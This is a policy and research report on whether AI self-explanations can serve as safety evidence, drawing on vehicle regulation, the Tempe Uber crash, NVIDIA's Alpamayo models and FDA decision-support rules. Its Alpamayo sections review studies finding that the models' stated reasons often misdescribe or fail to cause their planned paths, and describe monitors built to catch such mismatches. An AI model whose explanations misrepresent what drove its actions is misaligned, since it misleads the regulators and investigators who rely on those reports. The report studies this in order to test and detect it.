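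Simulation is also indirect evidence, and the EU rule requires manufacturers to validate it. They must compare the simulator's results with physical tests, find out which inputs affect the results most, estimate the uncertainty and trace every output to the software version that produced it. If a simulation model has random elements, it must be possible to rerun it and get the same result. The assessment ends by defining the conditions under which the simulator is good enough, and even then simulation cannot replace the required physical tests. The Global Technical Regulation also combines virtual, track and real-world testing, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A rationale generator also produces evidence about a vehicle, and it is hard to see why it should be examined less strictly than a simulator, particularly when engineers already know how to check a simulator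 against a test track.

The last part of the scheme is reporting after approval. In the EU, a manufacturer must report without delay any collision in which the automated system was engaged and someone needed medical help, an airbag went off or the damage exceeded a threshold. It must report some other problems within a month. It must also show in a yearly report that the vehicles perform on the road consistently with what the authority assessed before sale. These reports are especially important for systems that can recognise a test, because the reports describe behaviour in ordinary traffic.

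The UN texts still have gaps. In October 2026 the United Kingdom told the drafting group that some requirements in the Regulation have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. That month the European Commission listed testing safety cases and generating evidence for them among the subjects that need further work. GlobalAutoRegs lists both papers. What counts as good evidence is therefore partly unsettled, even for conventional evidence.

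### What the recorder keeps

The EU rule lists 17 kinds of occurrence that a driverless vehicle must record, including the start of emergency operation, a detected collision, a failure of the system and an aborted lane change. For each one, the recorder stores the date, the time to within one second, the position, the software version and a flag for the type of occurrence. The rule recommends room for 2,500 time stamps, or about six months of use, and requires protection against tampering.

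These records can establish that a vehicle began emergency braking and then hit something, but not how the software classified the object, because the required data include neither camera images nor the list of objects the software detected. An investigator who wanted to replay the moment without a cyclist in the scene would need much more data than the law requires.

One required item does look like a rationale, since the recorder must store the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate" for every occurrence. The rule does not define the form of the reason. In a conventional system it would probably be a code, such as one for a failed sensor, which a testing body can check by disabling the sensor on a track and then reading the recorder. A manufacturer might instead fill the field with a sentence from a language model. The wording does not forbid this, but the sentence would be stored alongside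 time stamps and positions and could be mistaken for a measurement. An authority could prevent this confusion by having the manufacturer label each entry as measured or generated.

Otherwise, the many explanations in the 2022 text come from people. The manufacturer must explain the functions of the system, its software architecture, its back-up arrangements and how it asks for human help. Requirements about the system's decision-making concern the manufacturer's analysis of it. The Commission amended the rule in March 2026 through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which ERTICO's *New EU rules for Automated Valet Parking* describes as adding technical requirements and validation procedures for vehicles that park themselves. (The EU AI Act affects vehicles mainly through type-approval rules of this sort.)

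The published summaries of the two UN instruments do not list the system's own explanations among what a manufacturer must provide. The summary of the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) doesn't list them either. The guidance covers the structure of safety cases, the credibility of simulations and templates for incident reports, and adds no new obligations. The Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

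A proposal from October 2026 comes closer. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the vehicle to tell its user when it has stopped handing over control, and why. The message is meant to give someone who expected to take the wheel time to act, but the proposal would not treat it as evidence that the vehicle is safe.

Two standards outside these laws also leave room for an AI system's explanations as evidence. Under UL 4600, a developer could cite rationales but would have to defend them like any other evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, addresses the safety of AI components in road vehicles, and NVIDIA refers to it when presenting its driving models. Its published scope covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, design measures against failures, software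 tools, testing, and the evidence for an assurance argument, but does not single out the AI component's explanations of itself. A regulator would therefore learn little from conformity with either standard about whether a vehicle's rationales are faithful.

American and British rules are at an earlier stage. No US federal agency approves an automated driving system before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a docket on 31 July 2026 for comments on new voluntary guidance, and will accept them until at least 31 July 2027. The agency's list of possible chapters, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, includes safety cases and data recording but not explanations from the vehicle. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 provides for an authorisation system, which the government plans to implement in full in the second half of 2027. The system's benchmark is careful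 and competent human drivers. The Act also creates inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame, and makes it an offence for a company to give the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety. A company might therefore be taking a legal risk if it presented its vehicle's explanations as accurate without checking them.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, published its report in November 2019. The board reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash using Uber's logs, which were far more detailed than the recorder data the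 EU rule now requires.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her to be | Where it expected her to go | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not into the car's path | Continued at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, a laser sensor) | Nowhere: stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere: stationary | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere | Continued |
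| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere: stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere: stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Dropped the steering plan and held back its emergency response for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow |

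The car hit her at about 39 mph. It had detected her when she was more than 100 metres away, and a car travelling at 44 mph (19.7 m/s) can stop in about 28 metres if it brakes hard, at 7 m/s². The sensors had detected her well before the car needed to brake, so the problem was in what the software did next.

The software predicted an object's movement partly from its previous positions, but discarded that history whenever the object's classification changed. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time its classification of her changed, the software again treated her as stationary. The system also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

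Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately, because they had seen false alarms cause needless hard braking. During that second, the software checked the danger and looked for another path, while Uber relied on the supervisor to act. If the software then judged that braking could not prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could. The log allows an estimate of the delay's effect. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and moving at 19.3 m/s. Had it braked at 7 m/s² from then on, ignoring the time that brakes need to take effect, it would have reached her at √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 m/s (18 mph instead of 39).

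The board named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing one. She had told investigators that she was looking at the driving system's display. Footage from a camera facing into the car showed her repeatedly looking down, and records from a streaming service showed that a programme was playing on her phone. The board concluded that the phone had distracted her. It had tested a person's explanation against records that did not depend on her, and it seems reasonable to hold an AI system's explanation to at least the same standard.

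### What a stated reason would have added

If Uber's system had also written a sentence whenever it updated its plan, it might have written "cyclist in the next lane, maintaining speed" about two and a half seconds before impact, and "object partly in lane, steering around it" a second later. Both sentences would have accurately described the plan at that moment, and both sound like competent driving. A reviewer sampling such sentences from the company's test drives would have had little reason to worry.

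Engineers had programmed the software to discard the tracking history and to wait one second before braking. These were fixed rules, not decisions made during the drive, so there would be no reason for them to appear in a text about the road ahead. The board could not have discovered these design faults without both the logs and Uber's description of how the software worked.

A full series of sentences might have been more useful. If the car had described the same object as "vehicle", "unknown object", "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle" within three seconds, an engineer could have spotted the problem during testing without knowing whether any of the sentences was faithful. But the logged classifications already showed these changes, and more reliably. A single smooth summary of each manoeuvre would have been easier to read but would have hidden them.

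The worst explanation would have come at 1.2 seconds, when the car was holding back its emergency response. A text generator trained on good driving would probably have produced "Cyclist ahead, braking", which is also what a reader would expect. An investigator who believed it might have looked for a fault in the brakes. The recorded brake commands would correct that mistake, if someone had kept them.

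A recorder that met only the legal minimum would not have settled much either. Under the EU rule, it would have stored the start of emergency operation and the collision, perhaps with the same time stamp, because they were 0.2 seconds apart and the clock may be off by a second. It would not have stored the changing classifications. If the "reason" field contained "cyclist in path", that would be correct for the last 1.2 seconds but would not cover the four seconds before them, when the car could still have stopped.

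Uber's engineers used a better method of investigation, running the recorded sensor data through a later version of the software. According to the board's report, the new version recognised a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Running the data through the original software with only the history rule changed would have isolated the effect of that rule. Tests like these can show which part of the software made the difference, and others can repeat them if they have the data and the right versions.

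They may be harder to carry out on newer vehicles. Uber's system had separate components for detection, prediction and planning, and each left records that an engineer could read. Some manufacturers now use end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the entire driving task. Japan warned the UN drafting group in October 2026 that it is hard to see how such systems reach decisions, that their behaviour can be difficult to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. The model might never produce a separate entry for "bicycle". A rationale could then be the only readable statement of what the vehicle took the object to be, and investigators would be tempted to use it in place of a classification log. But in Tempe the rest of the software acted on the logged classification, whereas a sentence from an end-to-end model may have had no effect on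 the steering or the brakes.

Replaying the moment would still help, if the manufacturer had kept the sensor data, the exact model and any random settings. The EU recorder requirements cover only one of these, the software version. The UN group plans to work on end-to-end systems in its next phase, with draft proposals due by January 2029. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities regulate the AI in vehicles by auditing how companies manage data, development and changes, partly to avoid having to approve each model update again. That would avoid much repeated testing, but a manufacturer could then retrain a model, and so change how well its rationales match its driving, without an authority retesting either one.

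## NVIDIA's Alpamayo: driving models that explain themselves

NVIDIA, the chip maker, publishes a family of end-to-end driving models called Alpamayo. Each model takes camera images and produces a trajectory, the path and speed it plans for the next few seconds, and a sentence giving a reason for the trajectory. NVIDIA offers these sentences in support of safety validation. Anyone can download the models, so outside researchers have been able to check the sentences against the driving.

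NVIDIA (2026) lists three generations of Alpamayo. Alpamayo 1, which the company's research paper calls Alpamayo-R1, and Alpamayo 1.5 each have about 10 billion parameters. Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, has 34 billion. Nearly all independent evidence concerns the two smaller models.

### One sentence and one path

An Alpamayo model has two linked parts. A vision-language model takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a sentence such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." NVIDIA calls this sentence a chain of causation. A smaller part, the action expert, then generates the trajectory as 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds.

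The link between the parts is looser than the name "chain of causation" suggests. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert reads the vision-language model's stored internal state for the whole sequence, which includes the images, the car's motion and the prompt as well as the sentence. In symbols,

*p(sentence, path | scene) = p(sentence | scene) × p(path | sentence, scene)*

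The sentence comes before the path and can influence it, so it is a chain of thought. But the last term also contains the scene, so the action expert could learn to plan almost entirely from the images rather than the sentence, and the output would look the same to a reader.

Both parts also use randomness. The vision-language model samples its sentence word by word. The action expert starts from random noise and converts it in a few steps into an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. The same scene can therefore produce different sentences and paths, depending on the random seed.

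Alpamayo's explanation and its planned path might agree because of how the model was trained, without one causing the other. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), people or a labelling model watch a recorded drive, choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, and write a sentence giving the decisions and their causes. Each sentence is therefore a labeller's opinion of why the recorded vehicle manoeuvred as it did. Alpamayo learns to write such sentences and to plan paths like the recorded ones, and the two will tend to fit each other because both come from the same drive. A later stage of reinforcement learning rewards agreement between the sentence and the path more directly, and NVIDIA reports that this stage improved consistency by 37 percent.

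The labelling rules also require annotators to include only factors that affected the decision. If a pedestrian stays on the pavement and the car has no reason to react, annotators should not mention the pedestrian.

### NVIDIA's claims for the sentences

When NVIDIA launched Alpamayo, it wrote that the reasoning traces "expose the logic behind each decision". In August 2026, when it made Alpamayo 2 Super available for commercial use, NVIDIA said the traces integrate with the validation workflows of Halos, its vehicle safety system, and "support AI safety aligned with ISO/PAS 8800 requirements". ISO/PAS 8800 is the standard for AI components in road vehicles. On its fact page, NVIDIA offers the traces to safety engineers for "ISO/PAS 8800 safety argumentation" and says they help diagnose whether a failure lay in perception, reasoning or generating the action. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens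 up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* calls the explanations "as much a regulatory strategy as a technical one", because a car that can justify a swerve should be easier to certify and defend.

NVIDIA does not say that Alpamayo's explanations prove a vehicle safe. In *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, it describes Halos as pairing Alpamayo with independent safety checks, and in the model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), it tells developers to test further with data from their own use. In a separate brief, NVIDIA bases its safety case on several standards, including UL 4600. On a cautious reading, the explanations are a debugging aid. But developers may read the term "safety argumentation" as an invitation to put them in a safety case, and a regulator would then want to know how often they give the real reason for the vehicle's path.

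NVIDIA's published scores do not show whether the model uses its explanations to drive. Alpamayo 2 Super ranked first of 37 models on LingoQA, which grades answers to questions about driving scenes, but a model can do well on this test without using those answers to drive. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, 2026) asked driving models what was causally relevant in a scene and found that, across models, accuracy on these questions was uncorrelated with trajectory accuracy.

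### Checking the sentences against the scene

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo 1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips, using a different random seed each time. They used keywords to find the objects and actions mentioned in each sentence. They then checked the objects against automatic labels of what was near the car, and the actions against the planned trajectory. The sentences scored 35.3 percent for objects and 49.6 percent for actions, an average of 42.5 percent.

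The object score is harsh on a model that NVIDIA trained to be brief:

*object score = objects both named and present ÷ objects named or relevant*

Suppose there is a car ahead, another in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement. The sentence "keep distance to the lead vehicle" mentions one of the three nearby objects, so it scores 33 percent, even though it may give the only reason that mattered.

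The same problem affects the study's most alarming figure, the missed pedestrians that Mayumu and colleagues report in 94 of the 282 runs for which they had labels, or a third. They count a pedestrian as missed when someone is within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, and the model's explanation does not mention a pedestrian. That area includes most pavements. The figure shows how often the explanation omits nearby pedestrians, but not that the model failed to detect them or planned to hit them.

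The omissions still count against NVIDIA's claim that the traces separate perception failures from reasoning failures. If a car hits a pedestrian its trace did not mention, an engineer cannot tell from the trace whether the model failed to detect the person or detected them and treated them as irrelevant. Invented objects are easier to interpret because no labelling rule allows them. Mayumu and colleagues found 25 (8.9 percent).

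Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, used human judgement instead of keywords. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator, which reconstructs scenes from real drives, and collected 150 pairs of a sentence and a trajectory. Annotators looked at the sentence and the scene without seeing the trajectory. They called a sentence reliable if it met three conditions:

- **Grounding:** everything it cites to justify the manoeuvre is visible and correctly described.
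- **Safety:** the manoeuvre it proposes would be safe in that scene.
- **Coherence:** the facts it cites are a plausible reason for the manoeuvre.

A sentence that omits an irrelevant pedestrian still passes this test, but 50 of the 150 sentences failed. Forty-three cited something false or unsupported, such as a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was in the next lane. Seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and six were incoherent (some failed on two counts).

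The failures were concentrated in the harder manoeuvres. Sentences about keeping in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, and those about following another vehicle in 40 of 52. Sentences about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42 cases, those about accelerating to overtake in 3 of 10, and those about yielding in 3 of 8. The last two samples are small, but the pattern is unfortunate for a safety case, because the evidence needs to be strongest where a wrong decision is likely to hurt someone.

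Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the one-third failure rate is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. One annotator labelled most of the pairs alone. A second person also labelled ten pairs, and the two agreed about reliability on nine of them.

### Checking the path against the sentence

The annotators then compared the 100 reliable sentences with the trajectories. In 26 cases the trajectory did not match the stated manoeuvre, for example because it stayed in its lane when the sentence described a lane change. The sentence was both reliable and consistent with the trajectory in 74 of the original 150 pairs, about half.

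Mayumu and colleagues had also compared sentences with trajectories, and found that how often they matched depended on the manoeuvre. Every sentence about keeping in lane or nudging sideways matched its trajectory. Sentences about slowing down matched 69 percent of the time, and those about stopping 62.1 percent.

Some of the failed stops may have been ordinary stops that were still in progress when the trajectory ended. The study counts a stop as carried out only if the planned speed falls below 0.5 m/s. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that brakes gently at 2 m/s² needs about seven seconds to stop. It would still be moving at 1.1 m/s when the trajectory ends at 6.4 seconds, and the study would record a mismatch.

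The perfect score for sideways manoeuvres conflicts with the findings of Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took the scenes in which a model's stated plan was to move left or right and checked which side its trajectory ended on. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes (46 percent), about the rate expected by chance. The median end points of its "left" and "right" trajectories were 1 centimetre apart. For Alpamayo 1, Mayumu and colleagues reported 100 percent, but Manalu, Wazir and colleagues found a match in 59 of 121 scenes (49 percent), and probably neither figure is right.

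The 46 percent figure is flawed because the end point of a path depends on the road as well as the manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the sentence reads "Nudge left" because a trash bin sticks out into the lane. The trajectory ends 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road bends to the right. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car moves from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left. The end-point method would count this accurate sentence as a failure.

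The end point is even less informative for a nudge, which NVIDIA defines as a temporary offset to get past something. A car that nudges left correctly may be back in the middle of its lane after 6.4 seconds.

Mayumu and colleagues define numerical tests for stopping, slowing and turning but none for a nudge. Because a reader cannot tell what would have counted as a failure, the 100 percent figure cannot be given much weight.

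Bends probably do not explain everything that Manalu and colleagues found. When Yu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the raw positions, it wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 matching pairs as mismatches, compared with 4 when they added the lane's position. Raw positions therefore misled it fairly often, but in a minority of cases. The annotators' 26 mismatches in 100 are the best available estimate, although they cover all manoeuvres, not only sideways ones. Remeasuring the 155 trajectories relative to their lanes would largely settle how much of the finding bends explain.

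### Describing an action and causing it

A driving model's sentence can match the trajectory without influencing it, or influence the trajectory without describing it accurately. The studies above compare sentences with trajectories, which tests only whether they match. Testing whether the sentence influences the trajectory requires editing the sentence, much as Lanham and colleagues edited chains of thought, and checking whether the trajectory changes.

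Manalu and colleagues did this with recorded driving. They let the model write its text, edited the text, and had the model plan a new path from the edited version. Any edit might disturb the path a little, even one that keeps the meaning, so they also paraphrased each text and subtracted the change that the paraphrase caused:

*effect = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase*

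If a false sentence moves the path by 0.9 metres on average and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the false meaning is the difference, 0.6 metres. The table gives the average effect in metres for three models on the same NVIDIA recordings. AutoVLA is a driving model that isn't part of the Alpamayo family.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |
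| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Have a language model rewrite the decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision with a template | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Black out the cameras (for scale) | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depends on having some text, but much less on what the text says. Yet the text describes the path well. On these recordings, AutoVLA ended on the side it had stated in 66 of 74 scenes, and on another dataset in 187 of 202. One possible explanation is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which could determine the text and the path separately. (AutoVLA's text is longer than Alpamayo's, and the edits to the decision changed only the passage that justifies the action, so the rest may have preserved some of the original plan.)

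Alpamayo 1.5 shows the reverse pattern. False sentences moved its path by roughly half a metre on average and by about 2 metres at the end. These comparisons are more trustworthy than the 71 of 155 result because each compares paths for the same scene before and after the edit, so a bend in the road affects both equally.

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's sentence, however, made barely more difference than paraphrasing it. Apparently the action expert can get most of what it needs from the images. A false sentence can still shift the path away from the one the images alone would produce.

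Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5 with a different method in *VLADriveBench*. They put the model on an empty simulated road and replaced its sentences with false ones. When the false sentences described a car that was not there, the model travelled 20.1 metres less than usual over 5.9 seconds. Sentences telling it to speed up lengthened the path it planned at each step. Reinserting the model's own sentence by the same procedure did not change the planned path at all, so the procedure itself did not cause these effects. Alpamayo 1 responded three to five times more weakly. The researchers attribute the stronger link between sentences and driving in Alpamayo 1.5 to the reinforcement learning it received.

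They also tested ORION, a research model whose text matched its changes of speed in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the situation. Alpamayo 1.5 did worse, scoring as low as 13 percent when approaching a stopped car, partly because its text still called for braking when the car was barely moving. But the effect of ORION's text on its driving had little to do with the text's meaning. One text that made it brake had the same effect when its words were shuffled, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

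| Model | Does the text match the driving? | Does a change in meaning change the driving? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Usually (Manalu and colleagues) | Little |
| ORION | Usually (Nguyen and colleagues) | Hardly; shuffled words work as well |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | In 74 of 100 cases where the text was reliable (Yu and colleagues) | Yes |

A regulator who only checked whether each model's text matched its driving would rate AutoVLA and ORION above Alpamayo 1.5. That might be reasonable if the text were meant to tell a passenger what the car is about to do. It would be a mistake in an accident investigation, because a text that had no influence on the car's path could match that path perfectly and still give the wrong reason for it.

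When the model's sentences influence its driving, an error in a sentence can affect whether the car brakes. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on the simulated road and inserted a sentence saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Alpamayo 1.5 had always stopped when it used its own sentences. With the false one, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. It never hit a stopped car, presumably because a car filling the lane is harder to overlook in the images. A developer who cites the sentences' influence as a strength therefore also has to show how often they are wrong. Yu and colleagues found that a third of the sentences in their sample were wrong.

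The size of these effects on a real road is uncertain. The simulator's images look different from the real footage NVIDIA used to train Alpamayo, and this difference probably weakened the model's vision and gave the sentences more influence than usual. Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits. Still, Manalu and colleagues found an influence in the same direction with real footage.

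### Changing the scene

Even if a sentence influences the path, the reason it states may be wrong. Checking that reason requires the other kind of intervention test, which changes the scene.

Mayumu and colleagues tried a rough form of this by blurring the front camera images and covering a tenth of their area. In 221 of 265 runs, both the sentence and the path changed, which they classed as faithful. In 38 runs, the path changed but the sentence stayed the same, which they call silent failure.

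The label "faithful" is too strong here because it applies whenever the sentence and the path both change, even if the new sentence contradicts the new path. Some of the 221 joint changes would probably have happened without the blur, since 88 of the 100 clips had produced different sentences when only the random seed varied. Subtracting the changes between repeated runs on clean images would isolate the blur's effect, much as Manalu and colleagues subtract the effect of a paraphrase. The silent failures are ambiguous too, because "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" can remain the right reason for a slightly different path.

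Manalu and colleagues changed the scene more precisely by erasing the object that the model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, from every relevant camera image. They then ran the model again. They did this with 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5. The model's new explanations never cited the erased object, which is good evidence that its explanations depend on what is in the images.

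The planned path did not always change when the explanation did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet it planned almost the same path. The truck was therefore probably not what determined the path, even though the original explanation sounded sensible. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so the example shows only that such failures occur.

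### Mismatches as a warning

If the model's explanation describes one manoeuvre and its plan contains another, at least one part of the model has gone wrong, and the car could react before carrying out the plan.

Yu and colleagues found some support for this idea. Their annotators also judged whether each trajectory would create a hazard if the car followed it. Among the 100 pairs with a reliable sentence, 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe (27 percent), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3 percent). Nine unsafe trajectories is a small sample, so they collected 15 more from unusual or hazardous scenes, and 10 of those were also mismatched.

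A mismatch between the sentence and the trajectory is a reason to worry, but a match does not rule out danger. Five of the 15 unsafe trajectories from the hazardous scenes matched the sentence exactly. Most mismatches were harmless, so a car that braked for every one would often brake needlessly.

Yu and colleagues then built automatic monitors to find the mismatches. The best one gave Claude Opus 5.5 the sentence, the trajectory and the lane position. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. A simpler monitor translated the sentence and the path into standard action labels and checked whether the labels matched. It caught 9 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms. Yu and colleagues modelled this simpler monitor on the published description of NVIDIA's training check, though their version may differ. If NVIDIA's check is about as coarse, the 37 percent gain in consistency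 is hard to interpret.

The monitors are not ready for use in a car. Alpamayo plans a new path every tenth of a second, while one large language model typically took 3.75 seconds to return a verdict. A specialised model that returns only a score took about a tenth of a second but raised many more false alarms. The approach also assumes that the sentence is reliable, which people had checked by hand. Of the 50 pairs with unreliable sentences, 8 had unsafe paths, and in those cases a monitor would be comparing the path with a bad instruction.

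In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) also propose using the sentences for monitoring. They degraded the camera images in 1,996 scenes with noise, fog and other disturbances. Yu and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1's path moved 5.3 times further when its sentence changed than when it did not. A changed sentence may therefore be a useful sign that the model is performing poorly. This doesn't show that the sentence moved the path, because a disturbance strong enough to alter one output is likely to alter the other.

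### Training for consistency

Developers can also try to fix the problem through training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a response from NVIDIA, since co-author Marco Pavone works at NVIDIA Research. The company does not appear to have answered the other studies publicly.

Researchers compared Alpamayo's outputs before and after reinforcement learning, starting with 200 scenes. The later version often planned better paths even though its stated reasons stayed the same or got worse. Better driving after training is therefore no evidence that the explanations have improved.

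They then trained a planner of their own to write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before planning a path. A second model, which they named Pinocchio, scored five links:

- the scene and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

The planner received a reward for consistent links as well as for an accurate path. After training on American roads, 61.4 percent of its outputs on German roads were consistent overall, compared with 43.4 percent for a planner rewarded only for its path and 57.5 percent for one rewarded for giving reasons like those in the training data. Its average path error was slightly higher than that of the planner rewarded only for its path, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17 metres.

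Google's Gemini model supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and also graded the final results, so part of the improvement may be better agreement with Gemini. But in an earlier check, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 percent of the links, depending on the type of link, so better agreement with Gemini is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The researchers also used AI to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their planner recognised the hazard and planned a suitable response because of it in 7.6 percent of cases, against 4.6 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance, though the researchers describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well they drive.

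Foutter and colleagues acknowledge the more basic problem that a planner can learn to write perfectly consistent text and still compute its path without using it. Training for consistency, like NVIDIA's own reward, improves the match between words and actions, but may or may not make the words the cause of the actions. Mismatches would also become a less reliable warning if the model learned to adjust its text to fit a bad path. To rule this out, someone would have to repeat the text edits and object erasures after training.

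### The newest model and the one in the car

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether Alpamayo 2 Super's explanations match or influence its driving, even though NVIDIA was releasing this model when it made its statement about ISO/PAS 8800. Yu and colleagues note that it became usable in the simulator only after their initial data collection. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) tests how well it follows passengers' instructions, but with one working camera and black images in place of the other six. The larger model's explanations may well be better than its predecessors', since NVIDIA trained it on about 3.7 million reasoning traces, compared with 3 million for the earlier models. However, its score on NVIDIA's own benchmark for reasoning in unfamiliar scenes rose only from 0.414 to 0.433, and that benchmark does not measure whether the reasoning affects the path.

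The model that drives the car will also differ from the one tested. NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres. Developers use them to train smaller student models, which then drive the car. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with such students around late 2026 or early 2027. A student might generate its own explanations, and their faithfulness could differ from the teacher's because the student has fewer parameters and has had another round of training.

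A developer could also have the teacher explain the student's driving afterwards. NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo's reasoning to grade smaller models, and Alpamayo 2 Super can write explanations for recorded drives. But the teacher did not plan the path and has no access to what determined it. Its explanation is also weak corroboration, because the student learned from the teacher and may have inherited its mistakes. For the car's safety case, the developer would need to run the tests with edited sentences and erased objects on the student itself, with the cameras and software version that the car will use.

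## US medical software: rules on showing the basis of a recommendation

Under US law, a medical product's explanations can affect whether the regulator reviews it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps doctors diagnose and treat disease. Congress has exempted some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about a patient. One condition is that the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation. A company whose language model gives good reasons for its recommendations might therefore hope to sell it without FDA review.

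### The four criteria

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The agency sets out how it applies the law in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests on samples, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body.
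2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

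The first two criteria concern the data the software uses. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Similarly, a language model can summarise a radiologist's written findings and remain exempt, but it becomes a device if it analyses the scan.

The third criterion rules out software for patients and software meant to replace or direct the professional's judgement. The FDA treats a list of options as support and a single specific output as a directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules.

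After notice and comment, the government can also withdraw the exemption from particular software if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the professional has to see

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that a company provide:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs as input, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be
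- a plain-language account of how the company developed and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical validation studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected

The company can write the first three items once and put them in the labelling. Only the last item has to come with each recommendation, so a model's rationale for one patient could supply at most a small part of what the FDA asks for.

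A doctor can learn things from the validation results that no rationale would reveal. In an invented example, a company compares its software with a panel of specialists in 500 cases and finds agreement in 460, or 92 percent. But among the 60 patients with kidney disease, the software agrees with the panel in only 40 cases, or 67 percent. A doctor who sees these results knows to be careful when using the software for a kidney patient. The software's reasons might seem just as convincing in the 20 kidney cases where it disagreed with the panel as in the 40 where it agreed.

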